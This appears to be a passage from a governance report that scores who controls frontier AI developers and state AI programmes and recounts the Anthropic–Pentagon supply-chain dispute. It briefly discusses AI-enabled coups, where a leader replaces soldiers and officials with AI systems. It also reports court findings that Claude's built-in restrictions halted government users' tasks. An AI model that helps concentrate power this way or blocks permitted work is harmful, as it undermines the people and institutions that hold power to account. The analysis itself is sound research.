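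Neither Amazon's nor Alphabet's stake carries ordinary votes. In 2025 Data Center Dynamics reported that Google had no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. It also reported that the US Justice Department had dropped a proposal to force Google to sell its stake. The stakes can still weaken competition, because if Google DeepMind wins a customer from Anthropic, Alphabet gains the sale but loses a little on its investment.

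The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a way to account for partial ownership in 2000. When one company owns a fraction b of a rival without controlling it, their method adds b times the product of the two companies' market shares to the sum of squared shares. Using the computing shares, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic adds 0.137 × 0.258 × 0.194, or about 0.007, and the effective number falls from 4.5 to 4.4. If Alphabet controlled Anthropic outright, it would fall to 3.1. The method was designed for companies competing over how much to sell, so it is only a rough guide to rivalry over who builds the most capable model.

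Supply and information ties probably matter more than the shareholdings. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Alphabet competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and rents it chips. SpaceX has also begun renting computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to the Los Angeles Times, so one of OpenAI's competitors can learn from its research. None of these ties lets the supplier appoint a director, and the contest scores exclude them. An analyst should list them beside the count of rivals, because a count of 4.5 overstates how independent developers are when they rent computing power from the same companies.

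### How often the lead changes hands

Shares at one date don't show whether the same developer is always ahead. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, OpenAI led for most of 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in March 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in August 2024 and xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. OpenAI regained the lead in between. Four developers therefore held first place within about a year.

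The squared-share formula can summarise such a record if the shares are the time each developer spent in the lead. Suppose over 24 months one developer leads for 12, a second for 8 and a third for 4. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and their squares add up to 0.39, which gives 2.6 effective leaders. The longest unbroken lead should be reported alongside this figure, because someone planning to misuse an advantage needs it to last.

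A ranking of released models can mislead in two ways. The lead may change because two companies released models in different months, even though neither overtook the other in the laboratory. A developer may also keep its best model to itself and could be far ahead without appearing so. Computing power is another measure, but Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

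### Rivalry between developers and contest within them

Competition between companies and competition for control of a company can occur in any combination. Frontier AI developers provide examples of two of the four combinations, and older industries provide examples of the other two.

| | Outsiders cannot win control | Outsiders can win control |
|---|---|---|
| Several strong rivals | SpaceX in 2026 | Microsoft in 2026 |
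| No strong rival | Standard Oil in the 1880s | AT&T in the 1970s |

Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil in the 1880s, and its nine trustees, who included John D. Rockefeller, owned most of the trust. AT&T ran more than 80% of American telephones in the 1970s, but around three million people owned its shares and none held a large block. AT&T's customers had almost no other telephone company to switch to, but its shareholders could at least have campaigned for new directors if they were dissatisfied.

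If all of SpaceX's AI rivals closed, the number of effective rivals would fall to 1 and SpaceX's contest score would stay at 0. The closures would still strengthen Musk's position, because researchers who objected to his decisions would have no other frontier developer to join.

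## Applying the scales to state-led programmes

The control profile also works for a government-run AI programme if the analyst first checks that the government actually controls the programme, then scores both the programme and the state above it. Such a programme has no shareholder votes to count, but the analyst can examine who appoints its director and who, if anyone, can dismiss the person who made that appointment.

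### Tests for a state-led programme

A programme is state-led if a government appoints its head and directs its main decisions. Government funding and ownership of the models are only supporting evidence of how far the government leads, because a defence ministry can be a developer's largest customer without choosing its chief executive.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also treats ownership as secondary. It argues that the word "nationalization" obscures the questions that matter, such as who has custody of a model, who may release it and who has the final say. Formal seizure of a company is the most extreme of a wide range of controls.

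| Programme | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who directs it | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | The energy secretary | Federal agencies, with help from companies | The energy secretary and the president's science adviser | Usually the research teams |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The president | Federal government | The president | It makes no models |
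| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not public | Largely the state | The city and bodies above it | The laboratory |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Abu Dhabi's government | Abu Dhabi's government | A government research council | The institute |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Its board, under a member of the ruling family | State and private investors | Its board | The company |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Its board, under the crown prince | The state's investment fund | Its board | The company |

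Only some of these programmes train their own models. The Genesis Mission mostly funds and coordinates other people's work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year, and MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Super Intelligence Force will not work as a research laboratory.

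The Chinese, Emirati and Saudi organisations do train models, but none is known to have matched the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Therefore, no state-led programme in the table counts as a frontier developer in late 2026. The scores show who would be in control if one of these programmes caught up or a government moved frontier work into it.

### Scoring the programme and the state above it

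Suppose the director of a national laboratory has a five-year contract that only a council of scientists can end. The council is formally independent of the director, but if the country's leader can replace all its members by decree, the rule does not protect anyone from the leader, and it restrains the director only as long as the leader wants it to.

Two-level coding scores control of the programme separately from control of the state. The analyst first scores the programme by asking who appoints and dismisses its director, then scores the state by asking how its leader came to power and who can remove that leader. The analyst records both sets of scores. Programmes rarely have an elected board, so the programme's contest score covers the director's post. It is 0 if one person appoints the director and 1 if a closed group does.

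The upper level should be the government that runs the programme. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute belong to Abu Dhabi, one of seven emirates in the UAE, so the person to score is Abu Dhabi's ruler. The seven rulers elect the UAE's president for a five-year term, but that vote does not decide who rules Abu Dhabi.

#### The personalism index

Polity's scales describe the rules for choosing and restraining a leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, measured how far a dictator had taken personal charge of a regime. They answered eight questions about each dictatorship for each year from 1946 to 2010. A "yes" to any of these statements points to more personal rule:

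- Senior posts depend on personal loyalty to the leader.
- The leader created a new party to support the regime.
- The leader controls appointments to the ruling party's executive committee.
- That committee does not exist, or approves whatever the leader decides.
- The leader personally controls the security services.
- The leader has set up a guard or paramilitary force loyal to him.
- The leader promotes military officers for loyalty or for belonging to his own group.
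- The leader imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial.

A statistical model combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the items that best separate personal regimes from collective ones. The index is especially useful here because it can change during one leader's rule. A party that shares power among a dozen people can come to answer to one of them within a decade, without any change to its constitution.

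The published scores end in 2010, so an analyst has to answer the eight questions for any current government. In China, Xi Jinping did not create the ruling party, but he chairs the commission that controls the armed forces and their senior promotions. The questions fit the Gulf monarchies less well, because three of them concern a ruling party and these monarchies have none.

#### The selectorate and the winning coalition

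*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) defines the selectorate, S, as everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, as the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. W is around half of the voters in a democracy, but may be a few officers in a military regime.

The sizes of these two groups determine how risky it is for a supporter to switch sides. Suppose a leader shares R equally among the coalition, so each member gets R/W. A challenger will also need W supporters but can pick them from anywhere in the selectorate. A defector then has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, and can expect

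(W / S) × (R / W) = R / S.

If R is 100, W is 10 and S is 1,000, a loyal supporter gets 10 and a defector can expect 0.1, so supporters have a hundred times as much to gain from loyalty as from defection. With a larger coalition, where W is 500, a loyal supporter gets 0.2 and a defector can still expect 0.1, so supporters have only twice as much to gain from loyalty.

This helps explain why the officials around an unconstrained leader may not use even a good written rule. It also adds to the argument about AI-enabled coups, since a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would need a smaller coalition, and its members would have more to lose by defecting.

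The theory is harder to turn into scores. Its original estimates of W were based largely on Polity's own ratings, so they add little independent evidence to a profile that already uses Polity's ideas. Outsiders also struggle to tell who belongs to the selectorate in a dictatorship. W and the selectorate are therefore more useful for framing questions about a case than as numbers in the profile.

### The Genesis Mission

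President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. Trump or a later president could end the programme with another order.

The energy secretary is responsible for carrying out the Genesis Mission and may choose a senior political appointee to run it day to day. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies the adviser as Michael Kratsios. The appointee would therefore have two superiors, and the order does not specify who prevails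 if they disagree.

Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, was already director of the Genesis Mission when the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* quoted him in November 2025. He still held the post when he spoke to reporters for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, so there is no change of director to examine yet.

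The order has no rule for dismissing the director or choosing the next one, and ordinary law covers only part of this. A president can dismiss Gil as under secretary at any time. If he left that office, his first assistant would normally fill in until the Senate confirmed a successor, unless the president picked another eligible official. But the Genesis post is a separate assignment, which the secretary could give to someone else.

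Genesis scores 2 for institutionalisation because Gil's superiors can remove him but have not tried to. It scores 2 for succession because the order lets the secretary choose the director, and Gil has no control over that choice. It scores 0 for contest. The effective number of controllers for the appointment is 1 because the secretary needs nobody else's agreement.

#### What Congress can do

Congress has more say over the programme's size than over its leadership. The order makes the work depend on available appropriations, and FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft instead recommended a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices. Gil, the programme's director, said that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress, which can withhold the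 programme's funding.

This restraint weakens if the executive can find the money elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputes accounts that his office diverted research funds to Genesis. Settling the dispute would require comparing what Congress approved for each research programme with what the department spent.

According to FedScoop, around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. If those totals don't overlap, companies provide up to a third of the resources. Tracing actual control would require the contracts, which would show what the companies could withdraw and how quickly.

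### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's leaders: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

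The Super Intelligence Force formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its charter calls for recommendations on strengthening the government's response under existing authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Such recommendations would not give the Force the power to appoint anyone at an AI developer. It has nonetheless told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

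Trump chose all four leaders and can replace them without asking Congress. The only handover so far involved an informal title. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton is the second "AI czar", after the investor David Sacks stepped down. No written procedure governs the title, so we can infer little from this handover about how the next one would happen.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the White House has released little detail about the Force, and that Representative Lori Trahan criticised the initiative for having no durable strategy backed by Congress. A body that depends on the president's support can disappear when he loses interest. The Force gets no control profile because it does not develop AI, but it would need one if Trump put it in charge of a training programme.

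### China's state laboratories

China has both private developers, such as DeepSeek, and laboratories that the state set up. These laboratories include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 and trains the Intern family of models. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach to the private companies as steering. The state allocates computing power, buys services, sets standards and arranges partnerships with state-owned companies, so it rarely needs to take over a developer.

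The legal basis for the state laboratories is partly public. China's Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, gives national laboratories a leading part in research. It calls for a director to manage each publicly funded institute, for staff to supervise, and for some competition in hiring the director. It does not specify who makes the final choice of director at a particular laboratory.

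In practice, Chinese Communist Party committees select or approve the heads of important public institutions, under a principle usually translated as "the Party manages cadres". The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that the leadership created in March 2023 to direct science policy, sits above the laboratories. Neither the commission's full membership nor the list of posts that each Party committee must approve is public.

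The Shanghai laboratory has had one known succession. Its director, the computer scientist Tang Xiao'ou, died in December 2023, and by July 2024 Zhou Bowen was appearing in public as director. Zhou had worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, so the choice was not confined to the laboratory's own staff. There is no published account of who considered the candidates or who ran the laboratory in between.

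An analyst can infer a 2 for institutionalisation, since the Party can evidently replace a director who has no authority over it. The succession score is missing because outsiders cannot read the procedure. The contest score is 1 if a committee really chooses and 0 if one official does.

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee elects the general secretary and could in theory elect someone other than Xi Jinping. But Xi has led the selection of the committee's members since 2017, so the Chinese state scores only 1 for institutionalisation. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, his other main office. He has named no successor, and a closed elite will choose the next leader, so the state also scores 1 for succession and 1 for contest.

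### Abu Dhabi's companies and institutes

The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is the clearer of Abu Dhabi's two cases. It is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body that Abu Dhabi set up by law in 2020. Najwa Aaraj took over from Ray Johnson as chief executive around 2024. The institute publishes its leaders' names but no rule for removing them, so its institutionalisation score of 2 is inferred and its succession score is missing.

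G42 is a company with private and state investors. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. In January 2024 the ruler created a council to direct the emirate's AI policy and made Tahnoon its chairman too. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board.

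It is therefore hard to say whether the state or Tahnoon controls G42. The ruler can remove Tahnoon, his brother, from the policy council by decree, but if Tahnoon holds G42 shares in his own name, he could lose every public office and still choose the company's directors. A full list of shareholders would settle this, but G42 has not published one. Until it does, "state-linked" describes the company better than "state-led", and its control profile should stay blank.

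At the upper level, no published rule lets anyone dismiss Abu Dhabi's ruler. Members of the ruling family deposed Sheikh Shakhbut in 1966, with British help, but they had no written right to do so. Sheikh Mohamed named his son Khaled crown prince in March 2023. The state scores 0 for institutionalisation, 1 for succession and 0 for contest.

### HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN builds data centres and trains Arabic-language models called ALLaM. Tareq Amin became its first chief executive, so at launch the company had never replaced a chief executive.

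The crown prince chairs the company's board, which appoints the chief executive. He also chairs the fund that owns the company and the economic council through which the government directs the fund, and he has been prime minister since 2022. Each step up the chain of control leads to him, so the effective number of controllers is 1.

A second shareholder need not change this. In October 2025 the fund and Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, announced a preliminary plan for Aramco to buy a large minority stake in HUMAIN. The state also controls Aramco, so Aramco's votes would belong to the same controller.

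HUMAIN scores 2 for institutionalisation, because the chairman can have Amin replaced and is not known to have tried. It also scores 2 for succession, because company law lets a board that Amin doesn't control choose the manager. It scores 0 for contest. HUMAIN is not listed, so its bylaws, board minutes and any limits on the chairman's authority are not public.

Scoring the state is awkward because it is unclear whom to score. King Salman is the formal ruler, and nobody can dismiss him for his conduct. The Allegiance Council, a family body, can act only if doctors find a king unfit. The crown prince runs the government, but the king can in theory remove him by royal order. The king did this in June 2017 to the previous crown prince, Mohammed bin Nayef, who never regained the position.

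It is safer to score the Saudi king at 0 and note that actual control lies mainly with the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Applied literally, the decision rule would give the king's power to dismiss the crown prince a 3. But the last use of that power brought Mohammed bin Salman to power, and nobody knows whether an elderly king could use it against a man who controls the government and the security forces. If the crown prince becomes king, even the theoretical right to dismiss him will disappear.

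### The four countries compared

The upper level in the United States scores 3 for institutionalisation because voters can remove the president. They voted out an incumbent in 2020, he left office in January 2021, and elections continued. This check is weaker in a president's second term, when he can't stand again. Congress can still impeach and remove him. The Senate has never convicted a president, but Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 because he expected to be convicted.

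| Case | Institutionalisation | Succession | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| United States | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 (inferred) | Missing | 0 or 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 2 (inferred) | Missing | 0 |
| Abu Dhabi | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HUMAIN | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Genesis and HUMAIN have identical scores at the programme level. Gil and Amin are equally restrained in the narrow sense that each can lose his job at any moment. The programmes differ in who can restrain the people above them. American voters can replace the president who chose the energy secretary, but Saudi citizens have no say over the chairman of HUMAIN.

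Good scores at the lower level can be a warning sign, because a director whom one person can dismiss instantly has little chance of refusing that person's orders. In a company with a strong board, several people share the power to dismiss the head, and any of them might support a head who refuses to do something dangerous.

### Two atomic programmes

No state-led AI programme has yet passed from one leader to another after a political fight, although the American and Soviet atomic bomb programmes both did, within seven years of each other.

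#### The Manhattan Project becomes a civilian commission

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army from September 1942. He answered to a small committee, the secretary of war and the president. No law specifically governed the project, and nothing specified who would control the bomb after the war.

Congress took up that question in October 1945. The War Department favoured an early bill that would have let serving officers hold the leading posts. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that would put the programme under civilian control. President Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

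The law replaced one general with five civilian commissioners. The president chose them with the Senate's approval and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The first chairman, David Lilienthal, started work before the Senate voted. The Senate confirmed him 50 to 31 in April 1947, after long and hostile hearings.

Appointing a commissioner required both the president and the Senate, so the effective number for appointments was 2 if the Senate acted as a bloc. For the commission's own decisions it was 5 if the members were independent. Both numbers had been 1 before the war ended. By January 1948 the programme scored 3 for institutionalisation, because an outside body had taken it away from its head and the change had lasted a year. A strict coder could object that Congress abolished Groves's organisation but never formally dismissed him.

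The commission had formal charge of the programme, but the president kept the largest decision for himself. In late 1949, three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and two supported it. Truman sided with the two in January 1950.

#### The Soviet project after Beria

In August 1945, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his long-time security chief, in charge of a Special Committee for the atomic bomb. Only Stalin could safely overrule Beria. When Stalin died in March 1953, no written rule settled who led the country or who could take the bomb programme away from Beria.

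On 26 June, Beria's colleagues in the Party leadership had army officers arrest him at a meeting. They immediately dissolved the Special Committee and gave its work to a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building under Vyacheslav Malyshev, an experienced industrial minister. In July, speakers at a Central Committee meeting accused Beria of approving a hydrogen bomb test without telling the rest of the leadership. A court sentenced him to death that December.

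The test took place on 12 August, 47 days after the arrest. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, kept his job throughout, as did most of the people who did the work. An observer judging the succession by the programme's output would have rated it a success.

The score for succession is nonetheless 1, because an inner circle chose Malyshev after removing his predecessor by force. Institutionalisation also gets no credit, because the arrest established no right that a later body could use against a later head. The Soviet case also shows how secrecy can protect a programme's head from his own colleagues. If the accusation was true, one man had decided to test a hydrogen bomb without the country's other rulers knowing.

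### What replaces boards, investors and rivals

Companies and state-led programmes face different kinds of restraint, and each has something the other lacks.

| Restraint on a company | Nearest equivalent for a programme | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The board can dismiss the chief executive | A minister or president can dismiss the director | One person may decide, without a vote |
| Investors can refuse new money | A legislature can refuse funds | Legislators may have no independence from the leader |
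| Shareholders can sue | Courts can review whether the government acted lawfully | Outsiders may have no right to sue |
| Accountants check the books | Public auditors and inspectors check spending | Classified work can limit what they see |
| Staff can join a rival | Staff can leave government service | A single national programme has no domestic rival |

An independent legislature is the strongest of these substitutes. American legislators used their power in handling the Genesis budget. China's National People's Congress, by contrast, has never voted down a budget, and the king appoints every member of Saudi Arabia's Consultative Assembly.

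Outsiders have less legal recourse against Genesis than against some companies. Shareholders with a large enough stake in Anthropic can sue over its public purpose. The executive order behind Genesis states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its officials, so an American who thinks Genesis has neglected the public interest cannot sue under the order, though other laws still bind the department.

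The order requires the energy secretary to send the president an annual report on the programme's computing platform, research and partnerships. The report goes through two of the president's own officials. A legislature or auditor can ask for more, but the order does not require the department to publish anything.

#### Secrecy

Military programmes can withhold their results and the names of those in charge, whereas listed companies have to publish their share structures and the names of their directors. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did. A change of name and a redesigned website can remove evidence used for an earlier score, so analysts should save copies of the documents they use.

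The Manhattan Project was far more secret. In 1943 the secretary of war asked Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wartime spending, to leave one of the project's factories alone, and Truman agreed. He became vice-president in January 1945 but received no full account of the bomb until he was president. Congress's power to audit the project was of little use while its leading investigator did not know what the project was for.

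#### Leaving

OpenAI's staff could threaten to join Microsoft in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had no such option when he left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience in late 1944. Security officers suspected him of spying, he had to keep his reasons secret, and the work continued without him. Soviet bomb designers lived in closed towns and could not leave without permission.

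Genesis researchers can still move to a company or a university. The Cairo Review argues that even a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, despite having the state's computing power. A government that put all frontier work into a single programme would remove the nearest alternative employers, and secrecy laws could stop researchers from using their knowledge elsewhere.

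### Proposals for a single public project

Some researchers want governments to create such a programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a race between technology companies or states.

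The proposal assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield expected the largest training runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, which would exclude all but the richest companies and states. He acknowledges that the case for the proposal would weaken if cheaper methods caught up or developers could spread training across many small data centres.

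The main objection to a single project is that it would reduce the number of controllers. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, argue that centralising development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Today OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX each have a different controller, so if one controller wanted to misuse a model, the others would have comparable systems. Merging the five would reduce the number of effective rivals from 4.5 to 1, and whoever appointed the project's director would gain the control previously divided among five controllers.

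Defenders can answer that accountability matters as well as the number of controllers. Nobody can remove Elon Musk from SpaceX without his consent, but voters can replace a president. An American public project might therefore replace several controllers who answer to nobody with one who faces elections. That change looks better if elections come soon enough to correct a mistake, and worse if the project gives a president the means to avoid elections.

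An allied project could keep several controllers, depending on its voting rules. Suppose its council has seven votes, of which the United States has three and four allies have one each, and a majority decides. The United States is pivotal when it joins second, third or fourth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5 and each ally's is 1/10. The effective number is

N = 1 / (9/25 + 4/100) = 2.5.

If every decision also needs American consent, perhaps because the chips require American export licences, the United States is pivotal in every position but the first. Its index rises to 4/5, each ally's falls to 1/20, and the effective number drops to about 1.5. If the United States instead had five votes out of nine, it could decide alone. The effective number would be 1, and the allies on the council would have no power over its decisions.

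## Scoring government power over private developers

A government can change what a private developer does without owning any of it. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its models, and it threatened to cut the company off from government work rather than trying to replace its CEO, Dario Amodei. A government with this kind of leverage partly controls the developer, alongside the people who control it through ownership.

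### Four powers and what to record about them

Governments have four kinds of power over a private developer:

- Appointing: choosing its directors or its head.
- Vetoing: stopping a decision, such as the release of a model or the sale of the company.
- Compelling: ordering it to act, for instance by handing over test results or filling a government order first.
- Punishing: withholding contracts, licences or access from a developer that goes its own way.

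The state can be a controller only if it has the power to appoint a majority of the governing body. A veto only lets it block what others propose, and a developer threatened with punishment can still refuse and accept the penalty. Together, though, these powers can give a state considerable actual control. A state that could block every release and order any model for its own use would have little need for seats on the board.

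The analyst lists the powers to veto, compel and punish, and any right to appoint a minority of directors, in a note beside the control profile. For each power, the analyst records who can use it, its legal basis, how often they have used it, and whether a court can reverse its use. The conditions that the attorneys general placed on OpenAI belong in such a note. Frequency is hard to interpret because a power that nobody has used may be obsolete, or companies may fear it too much to risk provoking its use.

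### Golden shares, Party committees and licences in China

A golden share is a small holding with special rights. In April 2021, a company owned by three Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the Doubao models, says the investment was for licensing some of its Chinese media services. In January 2023, a state fund bought 1% of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Before counting either stake as government power over an AI developer, an analyst should check whether the subsidiary trains the models or can give orders to the company that does.

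One seat in three may carry no voting power. If ByteDance picks the other two directors and they vote together, the state's director can never decide a majority vote. But if the subsidiary's articles let that director block certain decisions, each side would have half of the power over those decisions, and the state's 1% holding would raise the effective number of controllers from 1 to 2.

It is hard to show that China's golden shares have changed decisions, because the state could already get its way without them. In April 2018, three years before the state invested in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke-sharing app. It complied, and its founder apologised in public. A clearer example comes from the United States, where the government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of its sale to Nippon Steel. That September, U.S. Steel planned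 to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the commerce secretary threatened to use the government's veto, and the company dropped the plan.

Party committees are far more common than golden shares. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the company to support the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its formal role is mostly to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the charters of Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2018 and found that only a small minority of private companies had written the Party's role into them. A committee can still have influence through its members' other jobs.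 ByteDance's Party secretary was for some years also its chief editor, so he had authority over content in both roles.

The Chinese government's strongest formal power over the country's developers is probably a veto on release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. The internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so this power is in routine use, but the regulator does not publish its refusals. A company can sue a Chinese agency, but the Party also oversees the courts, so the entry for judicial reversal should read "possible in law, unlikely in practice".

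China also restricts what developers can sell and, reportedly, where their staff can go. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports. Any sale that included TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's permission. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. If the state was responsible, it weakened those employees' leverage over the company.

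### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

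That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

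Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the four-page case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

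#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A company can ask an ordinary federal court to review a designation under the older law, section 3252 of title 10. Under the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, it must instead seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Notice & Comment, a law blog, describes the 2018 act as rarely used.

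Anthropic won first in California, where Judge Lin on 26 March blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the older law. Her injunction left the department free to drop Claude, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that it "could just stop using Claude" if the worry was the chain of command.

On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

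Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers had retreated from their claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. They argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update, although the department and outside cloud companies test every new model before use. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to issue such an order.

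On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic might act from good motives but held that the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In at least one of these cases, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version.

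Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. The Clearinghouse's summary attributes the opposite view to her, apparently because a "not" is missing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,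 thinks the full court will probably take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

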